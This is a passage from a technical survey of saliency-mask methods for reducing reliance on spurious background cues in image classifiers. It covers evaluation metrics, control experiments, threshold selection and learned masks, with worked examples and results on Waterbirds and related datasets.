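- the share of the mask that lies on the object;
- the overlap, or *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area common to the mask and the object divided by the area they cover together.

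The *Energy Pointing Game* (EPG) score describes the saliency map before thresholding. It is the share of all saliency that falls on the object $O$:

$$\mathrm{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in O}L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}}$$

Suppose a waterbird on a lake covers 10 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 map. Four of its cells have a saliency of 5 and the other six have 1. On the lake, two cells have 5, four have 1 and the rest have 0. The total is 40, of which 26 is on the bird, so the EPG score is 0.65. Two of the MaskTune thresholds then give these hide-masks:

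| Threshold | Cells hidden | Of these, on the bird | Share of bird hidden | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean + 2 SD (4.04) | 6 | 4 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Mean (0.82) | 16 | 10 | 100% | 0.63 |

The lower threshold hides the whole bird, but the EPG score is 0.65 at both thresholds because it depends only on the map, so EPG can't help with choosing a threshold. A high IoU is good for a keep-mask but a warning sign for a hide-mask. As chance baselines, six randomly placed cells would hide 12% of this bird on average, and a uniform map would have an EPG score of 0.20.

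The numbers should be averaged within each group. If a mask hides 10% of the bird where the background matches the label and 80% where it doesn't, the average over the Waterbirds training set is 13.5%. That looks harmless, even though the mask hides most of the bird in the images that contradict the background rule.

The masked area is only a rough measure of the evidence removed, since a mask that covers a tenth of the bird may cover the beak. *Attention IoU* also points out that a map contains no information about colour, shape or texture, so a model that uses the wrong property of the right region still gets a good score.

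A good EPG score doesn't guarantee a robust classifier either. On the harsher version of Waterbirds, *AIM* reports an average EPG score of 57.2% for both a plain ConvNeXt-tiny and one with learned masks, but worst-group accuracy was 39.6% for the plain model and 77.1% for the masked one. On the usual version, the same masking setup lowered the EPG score from 68.3% to 63.0% while worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.7%.

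The score in *Attention IoU* tracked accuracy better on Waterbirds. It scales the map and the outline so that each sums to 1, giving $\hat L$ and $\hat O$, and then computes

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\hat L_{ij}\,\hat O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat L_{ij}+\hat O_{ij})\big)^2}$$

The score is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. As the share of training images with a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the average score of ResNet-18 models fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%.

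These values are easy to misread because the chance level is high. The example map scores 0.79, but a uniform map would score 0.51. For a bird that covers 15% of the image, a uniform map would score 0.41, so a score of 0.42 may mean that the map is barely concentrated on the bird.

### Train on each part alone

Outlines show where the mask is, but not whether a network can still learn the task from what remains. To test this, you can train one classifier on only the visible part of each training image and another on only the hidden part. Both should start from the same pretrained weights rather than from the ERM model, which has already learned from whole images. The test images also need masks, made from the predicted class so that the true label doesn't leak in.

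For a hide-mask, the worst-group accuracies have these likely meanings:

| Hidden part alone | Visible part alone | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | High | The mask hides the shortcut and leaves the bird. |
| High | Low | The mask hides the bird. |
| High | High | Both parts contain enough of the bird to recognise it. |
| Low | Low | Unclear: the bird may be in pieces, or both classifiers may have learned the background. |

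The table also applies to a keep-mask, which hides everything outside the most salient region. If MaskTune works on Waterbirds by hiding only part of the bird, we would expect the result in the third row, so this test could check that explanation.

Low worst-group accuracy can mean that the mask removed the bird, or that the bird is still visible but the water beside it is easier to learn. Retraining on a group-balanced subset distinguishes the two cases. If each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, the background doesn't predict the label, so accuracy above 50% has to come from the bird or from the mask itself. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so a balanced subset of the four groups has 224. That is probably enough to train a last layer on frozen pretrained features, but not a whole network.

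The test measures what a network can learn from each part of the image. MaskTune fine-tunes an ERM model for only one epoch, so it may not learn as much.

### Random and swapped masks

If masked retraining improves worst-group accuracy, the gain may come from damaging the images rather than from hiding the right region. Random masks of the same size control for this. Swapping masks between images is another control, which keeps the masks' typical position but breaks the link between each mask and its image. If the matched masks do no better than the swapped ones, fitting each mask to its own image did not contribute to the gain.

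Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Commentaries*, ran both controls on learned masks. A small network chose a point in each image, and the mask dimmed the image gradually with distance from that point, so it was a soft keep-mask. They then fixed the masks and trained new ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

| Masks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
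| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, matched to the image | 93.0% | 73.2% |
| Learned, swapped between images | 91.7% | 71.5% |
| Random position | 92.2% | 71.3% |
| None | 93.8% | 74.8% |

On CIFAR-100, matching the mask to the image added about 1.7 points. The masks' typical position added almost nothing, since swapped masks did about as well as random ones. The masks were also mild. Their Gaussian had a standard deviation of 15 pixels on images 32 pixels wide, so a mask centred on the image with a peak value of 1 would leave even the corners with about a third of their brightness.

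All three kinds of mask did worse than no mask. Raghu and colleagues expected this, because the background of an ordinary photograph can be useful evidence. The controls show that the learned masks beat arbitrary ones, but not that masking helps on these datasets. Masking did help on images of birds with misleading backgrounds, but that experiment compared learned masks only with no mask.

Matched masks can also outperform swapped ones even when they hide the evidence the task needs. Masks that always show the water and hide the bird are still specific to each image, and a classifier trained on images masked this way would do well on any test set where the water predicts the label. The comparison should therefore use worst-group accuracy.

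Random masks need to match the original masks in area. The random masks in the MaskTune digit experiment varied in size, so that control changed size as well as position. Wang and Lu used stricter controls, in experiments that replaced activations instead of masking pixels. Each control region had exactly the same area as the cue and didn't overlap it, and they left out images with no room for such a region.

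They also used a *sham edit*, which replaces a background with another of the same type, such as one lake with another. This changes the same pixels but leaves the cue in place. In masked retraining, a gain that also appears after a sham edit can't be due to removing the cue.

### Train on the outline of the mask

A mask can reveal the label even if it hides the right region. A test for this is to train a classifier on the masks alone, as black-and-white images with the original labels. A mask made of whole cells from a 7×7 map is 49 zeros and ones, so logistic regression is a reasonable start, followed by a small convolutional network in case the shape matters. With two balanced classes, accuracy clearly above 50% on held-out images means the masks contain information about the label.

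Masks computed from the true label are especially risky because their position can reveal the class. In the earlier 3×3 example, switching the class moved the peak of the map from the top left corner to the bottom right. A selector trained together with the classifier can even learn to encode the class in its masks.

High accuracy from mask outlines alone is not always a problem, however. An oracle mask has the shape of the bird, and a duck's silhouette is real evidence that it is a waterbird. Comparing accuracy across groups helps to show where the information comes from. If the outlines predict the label equally well on land and on water, the information probably comes from the bird or the label. If they fail where the background contradicts the label, the mask's shape encodes the background shortcut.

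This test can't show whether the second classifier uses the mask's outline, but swapping masks between images, first within a class and then across classes, gives some indication. Both swaps break the link between a mask and its own image, but only swapping within a class preserves the link between mask and label. If retraining works much better with masks swapped within a class than across classes, and the advantage disappears when the test masks come from random images, the classifier is probably using the outline.

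### Replace the mask with an oracle mask

To measure the effect of mask error, researchers can rerun the whole pipeline with human outlines in place of the saliency masks, keeping the fill, starting weights and training schedule the same. The difference in worst-group accuracy between the two runs is the accuracy lost to mask error. If worst-group accuracy is, say, 75% without masks, 85% with saliency masks and 95% with human outlines, then mask error eliminates half of the possible gain.

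If the oracle mask doesn't help either, better saliency maps won't fix the problem. The cause may be the fill, spurious cues on the object itself, or the layer where the mask is applied. On Waterbirds, for example, late masking with oracle masks did worse than no masking. The oracle result can also be too optimistic, because the mask's outline adds information about the bird's shape.

Damaging the oracle mask on purpose shows which errors matter most. Wang and Lu did this on Waterbirds with masks that mark the background as the cue. Their method doesn't black out pixels. It picks a layer inside a frozen classifier and replaces the activations under the mask with a reconstruction from the surroundings. The severe errors changed 40% of the mask's area, or moved the mask by 10% of the image's width or height:

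| Error in the background mask | Consequence | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 85.4% |
| Dilation | Covers part of the bird | 80.9% |
| Shift | Covers part of the bird and misses some background | 78.9% |
| Erosion | Misses background along the edge | 76.4% |
| Missing regions | Leaves holes in the background mask | 70.7% |

Accuracy stayed between 81.4% and 84.8% with mild errors (those that changed 10% of the area or moved the mask by 2%). The main results list 93.8% for the same method on Waterbirds, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute values.

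In this experiment, leaving some of the background uncovered hurt performance more than covering some of the bird, and Wang and Lu recommend making the mask slightly larger when the boundary is uncertain. The 80.9% figure for severe dilation is puzzling, though. If a bird fills a fifth of the image, the background mask covers 80%. Making that mask 10% larger hides 40% of the bird, and making it 25% larger hides all of it, so severe dilation should have covered most birds completely.

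The advice also may not apply to masked retraining. The errors occurred only at test time, after the classifier had learned from whole birds. If a training mask covers the bird, the classifier learns from the background that remains, so a generous mask could do much more harm during training. The experiment is worth repeating with damaged masks in the training images.

### Choosing a threshold requires some group labels

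These tests can reject a threshold, but choosing among several requires comparing the retrained classifiers. Average validation accuracy is the wrong measure because it favors masks that leave the shortcut intact. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected a MaskTune threshold this way and ended up with one of the worse ones. Measuring worst-group accuracy directly requires knowing which validation images contradict the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

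It also requires enough of those images. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is $a$, the standard error of the accuracy measured on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with 2 images per group, 8 with 25 and 4 with 100. Twenty-five images per group are therefore enough to spot a mask that hides most of the birds, but not to choose between thresholds whose accuracies differ by 5 points. Trying many thresholds makes the choice less reliable, because the highest measured accuracy is more likely to be due to luck.

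*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods using very few minority-group images. Eight of its nine dataset versions had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group made up 1% of these, which left only two validation images per group, so a group's validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

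One of their datasets consists of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, and the spurious feature is the colour cast of the hospital that made the image. In one version, the uncorrected classifier got 198 of the 200 validation images right. Each of the two minority groups had only two validation images, and the classifier got both right in one group and both wrong in the other, so its average accuracy over the four groups was 75%. On a large, balanced test set, that average was 55.3%.

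If nobody has labelled the groups, one could try to infer the labels from heatmaps. Delzer and Bender used *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of many images so that a person can mark whole clusters as relying on valid evidence or on a shortcut. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including both with CelebA hair colour. Some of the others took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature would have found the same clusters.

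Even when the SpRAy labels were usable, corrections often worked less well with them than with true labels. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the uncorrected model had an average group accuracy of 72.5%. Retraining its last layer on group-balanced data raised this to 82.7% with true labels, but only to 76.1% with SpRAy labels. RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to the spurious feature, reached 79.8% with true labels, but with SpRAy labels it reached 68.8%, below the uncorrected model. In a few cases, SpRAy labels gave better results than true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute this mainly to unreliable model selection with two validation images per minority group.

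Using heatmaps to choose the threshold of a saliency mask would also be partly circular. If the heatmap highlights the bird when the model used the water, both the mask and the group label may be wrong, and validation might not reveal either error. Labeling the groups by looking at the photographs is safer. For a known cue such as land or water, this takes a few seconds per image, and only the validation sample needs it.

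## Using saliency maps without assuming that salient means spurious

A validation sample with group labels can be used to reject a bad threshold and to check whether the salient region is the bird or the background. Decompose-and-Compose makes this second check, whereas MaskTune always treats the salient region as spurious. Other methods avoid this question by changing what the network is trained to do, or by computing the map only for images that the model gets wrong.

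### Decompose-and-Compose

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues start from a trained ERM model and keep everything except its last layer fixed. The procedure for each batch is:

1. Select the share $q$ of images with the lowest loss.
2. Split each one into a salient and a non-salient part with the elbow rule.
3. Treat one of the two as the causal part. This choice is a single switch for the whole dataset.
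4. Paste the causal part of one image onto the remainder of an image from another class. The composite gets the label of the first image.
5. Update the last layer on the original batch and the composites.

If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are masks that equal 1 on the causal parts of images $x_i$ and $x_j$, the composite is

$$\hat x = m_i\odot x_i+(1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j+(1-m_i)\odot m_j\odot b$$

The first term keeps the causal part of $x_i$. The second fills the space around it with the non-causal part of $x_j$, and the third fills the remaining gaps, where $x_j$ had its own causal part, with the batch's mean colour $b$. Suppose each image is a strip of four cells, where $x_i$ has a waterbird in cells 1 and 2 against a lake, and $x_j$ has a landbird in cells 2 and 3 against a forest. The composite has the waterbird in cells 1 and 2, the mean colour in cell 3 and forest in cell 4.

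The result is a waterbird on land, the rarest combination in Waterbirds, made from two common ones. This is one reason to select low-loss images, most of which come from the common groups. The other is that the ERM model's reliance on one part of the image is clearest in these images, so a single switch is less likely to be wrong for many of them.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues set the switch by running the whole procedure both ways and keeping the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images. On Waterbirds and Dominoes the two versions differed by more than 65 points, so even 25 labelled images per group would have been enough to choose correctly. But they also used the validation set to choose among 120 combinations of $q$, batch size and a weight $\alpha$, which takes far more labelled images.

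The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the composites count:

$$L=L_{\text{original}}+\alpha L_{\text{composite}}$$

About 95% of the original Waterbirds images have a matching background. With perfect masks, about 95% of the composites would have a conflicting one, so $\alpha=1$ would give matching and conflicting backgrounds equal weight. The value they chose for Waterbirds, 10, would put only 13% of the total weight on matching backgrounds, so the background would predict the wrong class. This did no visible damage, perhaps because the masks are far from perfect and the cutout of a small bird includes much of its original background. In their tests, any $\alpha$ of at least 1 greatly reduced the reliance on spurious parts.

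The table gives worst-group accuracies on the test sets. DFR, short for deep feature reweighting, also retrains only the last layer, but on validation images balanced across the true groups:

| Dataset | ERM | MaskTune | Decompose-and-Compose | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 86.4% (corrected images) | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 66.3% | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| Dominoes | 72.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
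| CelebA | 41.7% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 88.3% |

The Waterbirds row is not a fair comparison with MaskTune, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used the corrected images. The Dominoes results are more informative. MaskTune lowered performance there, while Decompose-and-Compose raised it by 16 points, probably because its inverted elbow mask can cover the whole digit. Part of Decompose-and-Compose's advantage may also come from tuning on group labels, which MaskTune does not use.

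The method does worst relative to DFR on CelebA, as one would expect when hair and face are hard to separate. The selection of images also matters most there. A variant that uses every correctly classified image, and so needs no $q$, reached 76.1% on CelebA but stayed within about two points of the full method on the other three datasets. The extra work after ERM training is modest. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report 18.9 minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 6.5 for MaskTune and 4 for DFR.

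Pasting without the validation step again relies on a fixed assumption about what the salient region contains. *BackMix* (2025), a method for recognising images of unknown classes, removes the most activated region of one image and pastes random patches of the rest onto another image, which keeps its label. This works if the activated region is the object, but if it is the background, the patches can contain an object of the wrong class.

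### Matching a pretrained model instead of the label

Hiding the bird is harmful in MaskTune because the picture of an empty lake keeps the label "waterbird". In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples*, Xiao and colleagues drop the label for masked images and fine-tune CLIP with the loss

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat f(x_{\text{cf}}),f(x_{\text{cf}})\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the whole image $x$, where $f$ is the encoder they fine-tune and $g$ is the classification head. The second term penalises the squared difference between the features that $f$ and the original pretrained encoder $\hat f$ extract from the masked and refilled image $x_{\text{cf}}$. They set $\beta$ to 30.

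For example, suppose the encoder produces one feature for birds and one for water. The pretrained encoder gives an empty lake 0 for bird and 1 for water. If fine-tuning has started to mix the two cues, the new encoder may give it 0.5 and 1. The mean squared difference is 0.125, which becomes a penalty of 3.75 after scaling by $\beta$. Training therefore pushes the bird feature back towards 0 on an empty lake, whereas training with the original label would have pushed the prediction towards "waterbird".

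This makes it safe to hide the object, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. The penalty applies only to the encoder. The head still trains on whole images, in which water predicts the label, so it can put a large weight on the water feature. Xiao and colleagues mention that the penalty may not regularise the head. The method also relies on the pretrained encoder to separate object from context, so any cues the encoder already mixes will stay mixed.

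Hiding the most salient patches and refilling them from one other image gave the best average on their five ImageNet test sets, but most of the improvement did not come from masking:

| Training | Average | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.2% | 39.5% |
| Feature matching on unmasked images | 51.3% | 45.3% |
| Feature matching, random patches replaced | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Feature matching, salient patches replaced | 53.1% | 48.0% |

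ObjectNet is the closest of the five to the problem here because it shows objects from new viewpoints and on new backgrounds. Even there, choosing patches by saliency added only 0.2 points over choosing them at random.

The masks also covered only part of the object. Xiao and colleagues compared them with the output of a segmentation network on images of dogs, cats and birds. At the lowest threshold they tried in training, the masks hid 39% of the image and 65% of the object. At the highest, they hid 10% of the image and 23% of the object. This fits their explanation of why refilling helps.

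They did not test worst-group accuracy. In 2021, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg proposed a method that handles the label more directly. It cuts out the object and then trains the network to lower the probability of the original class. It needs an outline or bounding box for every training object.

### Computing the map for a wrong prediction

When a model labels a landbird on water a waterbird, the map for that answer probably highlights the water, as in a Grad-CAM example in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025). Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, build a method called SCGS on this idea:

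1. Collect the training images that the ERM model misclassifies.
2. Cluster them by their features within each class, so that different spurious cues end up in different clusters, and sample 20% of them.
3. Compute a map for the wrong class with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also weights the individual gradients.
4. Keep the most salient region, and let the image generator Stable Diffusion redraw the rest with the true label as its prompt.
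5. Add the new images to the training set and train again.

For the landbird on water, the mask keeps the water and the generator draws a landbird into the rest of the picture. The misleading water stays visible, but it appears with the landbird label more often.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without masks. In the unmasked version, Stable Diffusion made new images directly from the sampled ones:

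| Dataset | ERM | New images, no mask | Grad-CAM mask | Grad-CAM++ mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaShift | 62.2% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 69.6% |

About half of the gain on MetaShift and Waterbirds, and nearly 80% on CelebA, came from generating more images like the misclassified ones, and the rest came from the masks. Combining SCGS with JTT raised the results to 78.4% on MetaShift, 88.3% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on CelebA, but JTT alone was within two points of that on Waterbirds and CelebA. Li and colleagues also list MaskTune at 86.4% on Waterbirds, well above SCGS, but that figure again comes from the corrected images.

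The method needs training errors, so it can't start from a network that has memorised the training set. It may also have very few images to use. If the ERM model misclassified all 56 Waterbirds training images of waterbirds on land and no other waterbirds, a 20% sample would contain 11 of them. For each class, Li and colleagues generate 40% as many new images as there are images in the other class. That is about 1,470 new waterbirds, or more than 130 per source image.

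A classifier can also make a wrong prediction without relying on a spurious cue. The bird may be partly hidden, or look like a bird of the other class. The map for the wrong class could then highlight the bird, and the generator would keep the bird and draw something else around it.

### Judging regions one by one

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to judge each salient region separately. An expert writes one short description per class. The method then computes heat maps for the training images on which the classifier is most certain and groups the positive attributions in each map into clusters, seven per image in the medical experiments. GPT-4o receives the image, the clusters and the description, and assesses whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second prompt converts its answer to yes or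 no.

Fine-tuning adds a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to the flagged clusters:

$$\lambda\sum_i\Big(A_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ lies in a flagged cluster and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The pixels stay visible, so there is no fill and no mask outline to learn.

One test used knee X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Selecting the most certain predictions helped to find the shortcut, as 56% of the selected images contained a tag, compared with 25% in a random selection. The gain in worst-group accuracy depended on the vision-language model:

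| Model | Flagged clusters that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The middle column counts only flagged clusters, so a missed tag doesn't lower it. The gain also depended on how the image was divided. With segments from an off-the-shelf model in place of the clusters, GPT-4o's verdicts were equally accurate, but the gain fell to 11 points because the segments often combined the tag with part of the knee. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that some cues can't be separated by region, and that experts may struggle to describe what they look for.

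One can also use the maps without calling any region spurious. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters the heat maps of validation images, treats each combination of cluster and class as a group, and passes these inferred groups to an existing method such as DFR. This did better than DFR with the true group labels on Waterbirds, but 2 to 8 points worse on the other datasets. The clustering is based on SpRAy, which gave Delzer and Bender much less dependable groups on their small datasets.

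### Swapping backgrounds without classifier saliency

If the spurious feature is known to be the background, there is little reason to locate it with a classifier that may have confused it with the object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a small separate network to find the foreground. For Waterbirds, one person marked the bird on a 16×16 grid in 287 training images, which took a little over four hours.

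The detector's output gives two masks per image. A strict one cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, and a more generous one removes the bird from the background so that no feathers remain. Uncertain patches along the edge therefore end up in neither part. An inpainting network fills the hole in each background, and the classifier trains on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after random rotation, scaling and shifting. At test time, the classifier takes ordinary images.

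The method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations itself, so it also works on the harsher version of Waterbirds, where no training image contradicts the correlation. These are worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Method | Usual training set | Without exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | 85.7% | 79.1% |
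| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Only AutoBackSwap and the 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, of all the methods in the table, do not collapse without the exceptions. Group DRO reaches about 91% elsewhere, and the left column probably understates it because Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. They did not test MaskTune or Decompose-and-Compose.

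The backgrounds don't need labels. Drawing each one at random from the whole collection gave 93.1% and 91.7%, since a background drawn independently of the bird can't predict its class. Filling the hole with the image's average colour also worked well, scoring only about 2 points lower than the inpainting network.

Errors in the foreground masks mattered more, especially when the masks left out part of the bird. Worst-group accuracy dropped slightly when the detector's 287 training masks included every patch with at least one bird pixel, but it dropped sharply when they included only patches completely inside the bird. Wang and Lu found the opposite with damaged masks at test time. For masks used in training, it therefore seems safer to keep too much around the bird than to lose part of it.

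On a synthetic dataset of four vehicle types, Roder and Schweighofer also compared the detector with accurate segmentations. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM, 87.2% with the detector and 90.1% with the segmentations, so mask error removed only about 3 of the 81 points that accurate segmentations gained over ERM. The benefit was smaller where ERM already performed well. On the easiest setting of Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds on different backgrounds, AutoBackSwap did no better than ERM (88.9% against 89.1%). AutoBackSwap also doesn't address spurious cues on the object itself.

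### What each method needs

| Method | Extra human input | Outside model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Group labels on validation images | None |
| Counterfactual masking (Xiao and colleagues) | None | CLIP, as the model to fine-tune and to match |
| SCGS | None for making the images | Stable Diffusion |
| Region verdicts (Koebler and colleagues) | A description of each class and some example verdicts | GPT-4o or similar |
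| ExMap | None for inferring the groups | None |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough foreground masks on a few hundred images | An inpainting network, which a simple fill can replace |

All the Waterbirds classifiers above also start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Relying on an outside model can be a serious limitation in a specialised field, since Stable Diffusion would have to draw a convincing pneumothorax, while a person can mark one on a few hundred X-rays. AutoBackSwap also used more information than is apparent from the table. Its training needs no group labels, but Roder and Schweighofer tuned its settings by hand using worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

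## Masks learned together with the classifier

AutoBackSwap trains its foreground detector before the classifier, so if the detector cuts off a bird's beak, training the classifier can't restore it. A fixed Grad-CAM mask has the same drawback, but a *learned mask* can still change while the classifier trains. One network, the *selector*, takes the whole image as input and selects which regions to keep, and a second, the *predictor*, classifies what remains. Both usually learn from the image labels alone.

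Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective that such methods maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the mask the selector draws for image $x$, $m(x,s)$ is the masked image, and $q_\theta$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the true label $y$. The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of regions kept, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A region is worth keeping if it raises the log-probability by more than it adds to the penalty.

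Without a sparsity penalty, training gives the selector little pressure to hide anything. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, removed this penalty when training on CIFAR-100, and the masks became almost uniformly white, keeping nearly the whole image.

### Gradients through a yes-or-no mask

The predictor can train by ordinary backpropagation, but the selector can't, because a mask value of 0 or 1 doesn't move when the selector's output changes slightly. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Most designs get around this with *Gumbel-softmax*, which adds noise to the selector's output and then applies a smooth function. For a single region, the calculation is

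$$\tilde s=\sigma\Big(\frac{a+g}{T}\Big),\qquad b=\mathbb{1}[\tilde s>0.5]$$

where $a$ is the selector's score for the region, $g$ is random noise from a logistic distribution, $T$ is a temperature, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The hard value $b$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$. The *straight-through estimator* then uses $b$ in the forward pass and the gradient of $\tilde s$ in the backward pass, as if the mask had been soft.

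For example, suppose an image shows a waterbird on water, the selector gives the background a score of 0.4, the noise is 0.6 and the temperature is 1. The soft value is $\sigma(1)=0.73$, so the hard value is 1 and the predictor receives the background at full strength. Suppose also that training has just begun and the predictor uses only the background, which adds 1 to the score of the right answer. The logistic loss then has a gradient of −0.27 with respect to the mask value. Multiplying this by the slope of the soft value, 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, gives a gradient of −0.053 with respect to the selector's score. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the score to 0.45 and the probability of keeping the background from 60% to 61%.

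When an image shows a waterbird on land, the background supports the wrong answer, so the gradient for the background's score is +0.14 and the score falls. But if 95% of the images have a matching background, the average gradient is −0.043, and the selector learns to keep the background. The bird's score gets no gradient from the classification loss, because the predictor doesn't use the bird yet. A penalty on area makes this worse, since keeping the bird adds to the penalty without lowering the classification loss. The predictor may learn to recognise birds later, but by then the selector may be hiding them.

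Choosing the temperature involves a compromise. At 0.1, the soft value in the example would be almost exactly 1, like the hard value it stands in for, but its slope would fall to about 0.0005, so the selector would hardly learn from that image.

### Learning only the centre of the mask

Raghu and colleagues use Gaussian masks and learn only where to centre them. The masks change smoothly as the centre moves, which avoids yes-or-no choices. For 224×224 bird photographs, the masks have a standard deviation of 50 pixels. If the peak value is 1, about a fifth of the image keeps more than half its brightness, and the corners are nearly black.

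They also train the mask network on a different loss. The classifier minimises the training loss $L_T$, while the mask network minimises the loss $L_V$ on separate validation images. The mask parameters $\phi$ affect the validation loss through the classifier's trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial\phi}=\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial\hat\theta}\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\phi},\qquad
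\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\phi}=-\Big[\frac{\partial^2L_T}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\Big]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L_T}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi^\top}$$

The second formula describes how the trained weights would shift if the masks changed. If the training loss were $(\theta-\phi)^2/2$, the best $\theta$ would equal $\phi$, and the formula correctly gives −1 × (−1) = 1. For a real network, the matrix in brackets has a row for every weight and is far too large to invert, so Raghu and colleagues approximate its inverse with a single term of a series. They alternate between updating the mask network and updating a ResNet-18. To evaluate the masks, they again train new classifiers with the mask network fixed, and they mask the test images too.

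They tested this with the TravelingBirds recipe. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.5% on the test set, which has shuffled backgrounds, and fell from 78.8% to 74.7% on the validation set. So the masks reduced the classifier's dependence on the background, but it still misclassified about seven in ten test images.

In the published examples, the masks mostly show the bird. This is a little surprising, because the validation images had the same link between species and background as the training images, so a mask network that showed only the background could also have reached a low validation loss. Perhaps a single blob was more informative over the bird than over the background, but that depends on the dataset. Validation images without the background correlation would favor masks that show the bird, but collecting them requires knowing about the correlation.

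### Binary masks on feature maps

A Gaussian can't follow the outline of a bird. The method in *AIM* learns a yes-or-no value for every cell of several feature maps. In ConvNeXt-tiny, the stages of the network produce grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 cells. AIM lets the network process the whole image and then works back from the coarsest grid:

1. At the 7×7 stage, a small convolutional network reads the feature map and produces a binary mask with Gumbel-softmax.
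2. A parallel branch processes the same features, and AIM multiplies the result by the mask.
3. AIM enlarges the masked features to 14×14 and adds them to the masked features of that stage, which has a mask of its own. One variant continues to 28×28.
4. A classifier reads the sum. Each stage also has its own classification loss.

Because AIM adds the stages together, a place in the image drops out completely only if the masks of all stages hide it.

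A second loss controls how much each mask keeps. It is $(r-\tau)^2$ with a weight of 6, where $r$ is the share of active cells and $\tau$ is the target share. The target starts at 100% and falls gradually to 25% or 35%, so the network can learn from complete feature maps first. A mask that keeps half of the cells when the target is 25% adds 6 × 0.0625 = 0.375 to the total loss.

Working backwards turned out to be important. An alternative version applied each mask before the next stage of the network, so later stages received only what earlier masks had kept. On Waterbirds, these masks stayed fully active even with the area loss. On the ordinary CUB photographs, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 88.8% for the standard design. A plausible reason is that the early masks are set before the network has recognised the object, so a mistake there removes information from all later stages, whereas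 AIM's backbone always processes the unmasked image.

On Waterbirds, lowering the target from 40% to 10% raised worst-group accuracy from 91.9% to 94.0% in the variant that stops at 14×14. The same network without AIM got 79.6%, so most of the gain was already there at 40%, the loosest target. Some of the gain may come from the additional layers and classification losses, since no ablation removes the masks while keeping the path back through the stages. AIM doesn't depend on the bird being in the middle, since it also beat the plain network, 79.3% to 77.0%, on CUB images cropped so that the bird was off-centre.

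*AIM* describes the result as "what you see causes what you get", but its masks are late masks, so pixels outside the visible region can still affect the prediction.

### Discovering parts and classifying only those

iFAM, short for "inherently faithful attention maps", is the two-stage vision transformer of Aniraj and colleagues. It chooses the mask with one transformer and classifies with another, which receives only the selected tokens.

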